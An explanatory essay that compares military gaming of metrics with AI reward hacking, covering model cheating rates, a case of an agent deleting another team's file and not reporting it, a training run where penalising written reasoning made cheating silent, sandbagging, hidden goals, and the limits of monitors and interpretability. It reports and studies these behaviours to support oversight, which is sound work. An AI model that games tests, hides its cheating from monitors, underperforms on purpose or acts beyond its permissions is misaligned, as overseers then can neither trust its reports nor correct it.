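The security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The results below come from the tracker, except those for Anthropic's models and the two worst models, which come from InternetUA.

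| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A range this wide is good evidence that cheating is not an unavoidable result of training and that developers can reduce it. The low scores still call for caution. Even 0.8 percent would mean 8,000 cheated tasks per million if real work resembled the scenarios. The cheating rate is also now a proxy measure that companies have a commercial reason to lower. A developer could lower it by making its models more honest or by training away only the kinds of cheating that tests like this one detect. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes the second approach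 harder. The Navy's reactor school in effect did the opposite, hardly changing its exams while old copies circulated for years.

Telling a model not to cheat doesn't reliably stop it. MIRI lists one set of tests in which a model cheated 80 percent of the time with the original instructions and 95 percent of the time when the testers asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. The increase may be chance, but the request didn't help. The Army's study group likewise expected little from ordering officers to tell the truth.

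### What happened when Google punished open cheating

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, as if an officer had to think aloud while filling in his report. Developers read this text, or have another program read it, to look for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for cheating to the written reasoning.

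According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent during training, while features of the model's solutions that usually go with cheating became 26 percent more common. Over the same period, the share of cheats left unmentioned in the model's reasoning rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

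If the 26 percent is a fair guide to the total amount of cheating, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end. We can split them into those the model wrote about and those it did not:

- Silent cheats rose from 11.2 to 126 × 0.364 ≈ 46.
- Open cheats fell from 88.8 to 126 × 0.636 ≈ 80.

By this estimate, silent cheating roughly quadrupled, while open cheating fell by only a tenth. A monitor that searched for suspicious words would have recorded a 61 percent improvement.

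In the earlier audit example, an hour of honest work earned 1 point and an hour of padding earned 3, minus 5 if caught. Suppose an AI system is trained with the same payoffs, and the scoring catches 90 percent of open cheating but only 20 percent of silent cheating. Open cheating then earns an average of 3 − 5 × 0.9 = −1.5 points, and silent cheating earns 3 − 5 × 0.2 = 2. Silent cheating earns more than honest work, so training will favour it. In much the same way, armies that punished people for reporting bad news received fewer reports of it.

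This was a small run that did not contribute to any model Google released, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But in a similar run with the reasoning hidden, the amount of writing about cheating stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the silence, and Google gives this as its reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

### Is a training score really like a body count?

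The comparison with armies assumes that a developer's score is a proxy measure in the same sense as a body count. Neth's forthcoming philosophy paper, *Against Proxy Optimization*, supports this assumption, with conditions. The paper builds on a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which the true value of a situation depends on several features and the proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one feature means less of another. Under these assumptions, maximizing the proxy drives every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible level.

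In Neth's main example there are two good things, *x* and *y*, and true value is *x* + *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and the limit on resources is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The proxy is *x* alone. In the South Vietnamese navy's case, *x* might be searches of fishing boats and *y* time in dangerous waters. One path from a start of 3 and 3 looks like this:

| *x* (measured) | *y* (unmeasured) | True value |
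|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first there is slack, so pursuing the proxy does some good. After that, each small gain in *x* reduces *y* by a whole unit. An evaluator who saw only the first column would think things were improving throughout.

But if the start is 2 and 2, with a true value of 4, the final 4.25 is a slight improvement, so proxies do not always do harm. Neth shows that they eventually will if some unmeasured feature starts in decent shape and losing all of it would leave things worse than they were at the start. Those conditions plausibly hold for a model that developers already find useful and mostly honest. Neth adds that AI training puts heavy pressure on its proxies, and that a widely used system can do much more damage than one person can.

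The theory predicts what happens in the long run but not how soon. It also leaves out strategic behaviour. Nobody in the model lies about *x* or conceals a fall in *y*, so it describes the fishing-boat searches much better than an invented body count or a silent cheat.

Neth thinks it can help to change the proxy from time to time, roughly as Ukraine does with its point values. But this requires someone who can tell which unmeasured things have begun to get worse. A less demanding remedy is to stop as soon as things seem to be getting worse overall, though MACV could not reliably tell even that in 1967. With AI, this remedy also depends on the system allowing people to switch it off.

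### What developers can borrow from armies

On a hopeful reading of the military record, armies know a lot about gaming and have worked out ways to catch it. AI developers can also use cross-checks, independent inspectors and tests that resemble the real job, often more cheaply than armies can.

Outside inspection of AI developers has already begun. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR had access, for its first Frontier Risk Report, to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. *Newsweek*'s reporters had no such access to the 9th Infantry Division. Developers also record some problems themselves. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by its Claude models during tests and internal use.

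A battle happens once, but a developer can run the same model on the same task a thousand times and change one detail each time. If the model does well only when it can reach the scoring code, that is strong evidence of cheating. Epoch AI's researchers could judge the two models' inventions partly because they already knew how much a good method would improve results.

Developers can also mix tasks that nobody could complete honestly in with ordinary ones, and count how often a model reports success on them. The Army created a test of this kind by accident when it required more training than any company could fit into a year.

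Finally, developers can record everything an agent types and every program it runs. In the audit example, padding stopped being worthwhile once the chance of an audit rose above 0.4. An army seldom had the resources to check that many reports, but an automated monitor can read every log. However, if the monitor detects only a third of the cheats, reading every log is equivalent to an audit rate of about 0.33, still below the 0.4 needed to deter cheating.

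### Why the same companies might not act

On a pessimistic reading, armies had most of these tools and seldom used them in time. MACV published both the body count and the number of captured weapons for Speedy Express, but it took an outsider to compare them. An AI company could likewise hold complete logs and have reasons not to examine them closely, because high scores help it attract customers and investors.

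Inspectors may also depend on the companies they inspect. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. The CIA's director gave MACV a similar power over the estimate of enemy strength in 1967. The result was much better in METR's case, because its summary was unflattering to OpenAI and disclosed the arrangement at the top. But readers cannot tell whether OpenAI asked for changes.

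Action on reward hacking has been mixed so far. METR described the problem publicly in June 2025, while it was still emerging, whereas the public didn't learn of the Concerned Sergeant's letters for decades. A year later, METR detected its highest rate of reward hacking yet in an OpenAI model. Five months after that, OpenAI's newest models had the lowest rates in Gray Swan's comparison. The tests differ, so these results don't prove that OpenAI fixed the problem, but they are more encouraging than anything that happened to the body count between 1967 and 1972. Other companies released models that cheated in more than half of Gray Swan's runs.

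Unlike MACV, developers have a strong financial incentive to prevent cheating on software tasks, because customers will complain if the software they paid for doesn't work. The incentive is weaker where customers cannot easily check the result, as with the research write-ups in Epoch AI's experiment.

### A hundred soldiers and a hundred copies

The military frauds often came to light because someone involved had a conscience, or at least feared being caught. Examples include the Osprey mechanic, the sailor at Charleston and the Colombian soldier who went to the United Nations. These people shared their institution's culture and usually its goals, which is why the fraud bothered them. People in these institutions also talked to each other, so secrets were hard to keep.

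Copies of an AI model may give much less protection. Suppose that 100 soldiers know about a fraud and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent.

If 100 copies of a model all respond identically to the same situation, the chance that any of them reports it stays at about 2 percent. Both figures describe extreme cases. Soldiers do not decide independently, since fear of reprisals can keep a whole unit from reporting, and copies of a model can respond differently because of their instructions or chance. But a developer who asks one copy to inspect another's work should not treat their agreement as a second opinion. A model from a different developer would probably be a better inspector, though it may have learned some of the same ways to game evaluations.

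The similarity between copies also makes inspection more informative. A developer who finds that a model cheats in a certain situation learns what thousands of copies are likely to do there, and can correct them all at once. Finding one battalion that pads its reports gives a general little information about the next, because it has a different commander.

Interviews are less useful with models than with officers. The officers Wong and Gerras interviewed eventually admitted to false reporting, and the generals Kinnard surveyed were frank once he had promised them anonymity. The models that METR tested in 2025 disavowed cheating when asked and cheated anyway. Evaluators have no obvious equivalent of a promise of anonymity, or of a posting away from the unit, that would make a model's answers more reliable. But people at the company can read the model's logs, and their consciences may lead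 them to report what they find.

False positive killings in Colombia nearly disappeared once soldiers had less to gain from them and more to fear. But training changes an AI model itself, so the model can keep cheating after the scoring ends and customers start using it. Removing a bad reward will help the next model, but the developer may have to retrain or withdraw the present one.

### Gaming a score and holding a different goal

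People who study AI safety worry about reward hacking, but they also worry about a system that has a goal its designers would reject and behaves well in tests because this helps it reach that goal. Such a system might not need to cheat. Nearly all of the military cases resemble reward hacking. The missile officers shared answers, but there is no sign that they wanted the missiles to fail, and Leberman falsified his squadron's records partly to protect its aircraft.

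An enemy agent who joined a missile crew would be a military example of the second problem. He would study hard, score 100 on every exam without help and perform perfectly in the simulator, because he needs the post. Auditing his exams would find nothing, and neither would watching him on duty until the day he acted. Cross-checks look for differences between reported and real results, and his reported results would be accurate.

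Some invented numbers show how little a clean record would prove. Suppose that there is a 10 percent chance that a model is a habitual cheat and that a good cross-check would miss a habitual cheat only 20 percent of the time, while an honest model passes 95 percent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is a cheat falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3 percent.

Now suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance that the model has a hidden goal and always behaves perfectly when it is being tested. After it passes, that chance is

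(0.1 × 1) ÷ (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 10.5 percent.

The test helped detect the cheating model but not the one with the hidden goal. Passing slightly raised the suspicion of a hidden goal, because honest models sometimes fail.

The two problems may be connected, which would make tests for cheating more useful. METR thought in 2025 that the models it caught cheating understood what users wanted but seemed misaligned with it. An August 2026 study by Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to InternetUA. In earlier experiments, models that learned to cheat also, under some conditions, deceived people, sabotaged work and pretended to accept the developer's aims. If the connection is dependable, a developer who finds cheating early is warned that the model may misbehave in these other ways. A model that doesn't cheat is harder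 to interpret, because it may have learned better values or may only have learned to avoid the kinds of cheating that testers look for.

A hidden goal could also lead a system to do badly on purpose. Alongside its assessment of dangerous abilities, Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon has a section on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms. A military inspector would seldom suspect this, because most officers in these cases were trying to look better than they were.

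Outside inspectors have begun to examine AI systems' motives as well as their scores. After its work at the four companies, METR concluded that agents the companies used internally plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on its own without human knowledge. This conclusion is about what could happen and does not mean that METR found such a deployment.

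To catch a hidden goal, a developer needs evidence of what a model does when good behaviour isn't simply the best way to pass the evaluation, and the model's written reasoning can help. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes tests in which researchers gave models clues to the answers. When a model could use a clue only by reasoning in writing, that writing almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used the clue. Complicated plans should therefore be harder to hide than simple tricks, at least for models that have to write in order to plan.

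That advantage is shrinking. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Developers can also examine the numerical activity inside a model while it works, whereas no inspector general could examine Ewell's thoughts to find out whether he believed his division's body count. Anthropic's interpretability team, to which Lindsey belongs, used to aim mainly to explain fully how models work. That proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on research that could improve safety within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar change by a team at Google DeepMind.

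Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text has proved more practical, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. Anthropic's team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. A developer who trained models to produce innocent-looking readings might also make the tools less informative, as Google's penalty did with written reasoning.
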